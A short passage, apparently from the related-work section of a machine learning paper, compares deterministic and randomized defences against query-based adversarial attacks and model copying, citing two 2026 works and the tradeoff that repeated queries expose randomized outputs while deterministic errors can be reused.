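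Other designers have chosen deterministic defences because attackers can repeat queries. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) protects a classifier by making its scores misleading to attackers who use them to guide their search. A randomized version is easier to analyse, but an attacker can repeat a query until two different outputs appear and work out which one to follow. The paper therefore recommends the deterministic version, which behaves similarly in practice.

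*ADS-C* (2026) makes the same choice for a related problem, preventing others from copying a model by training on its answers. It changes answers based only on the input, so repeating a query reveals nothing new. But if it answers an input wrongly, it does so every time. This drawback is more serious for adversarial examples, because an attacker who finds one such input can reuse it with certain success, whereas against a mixture the same input may fail on the next try.
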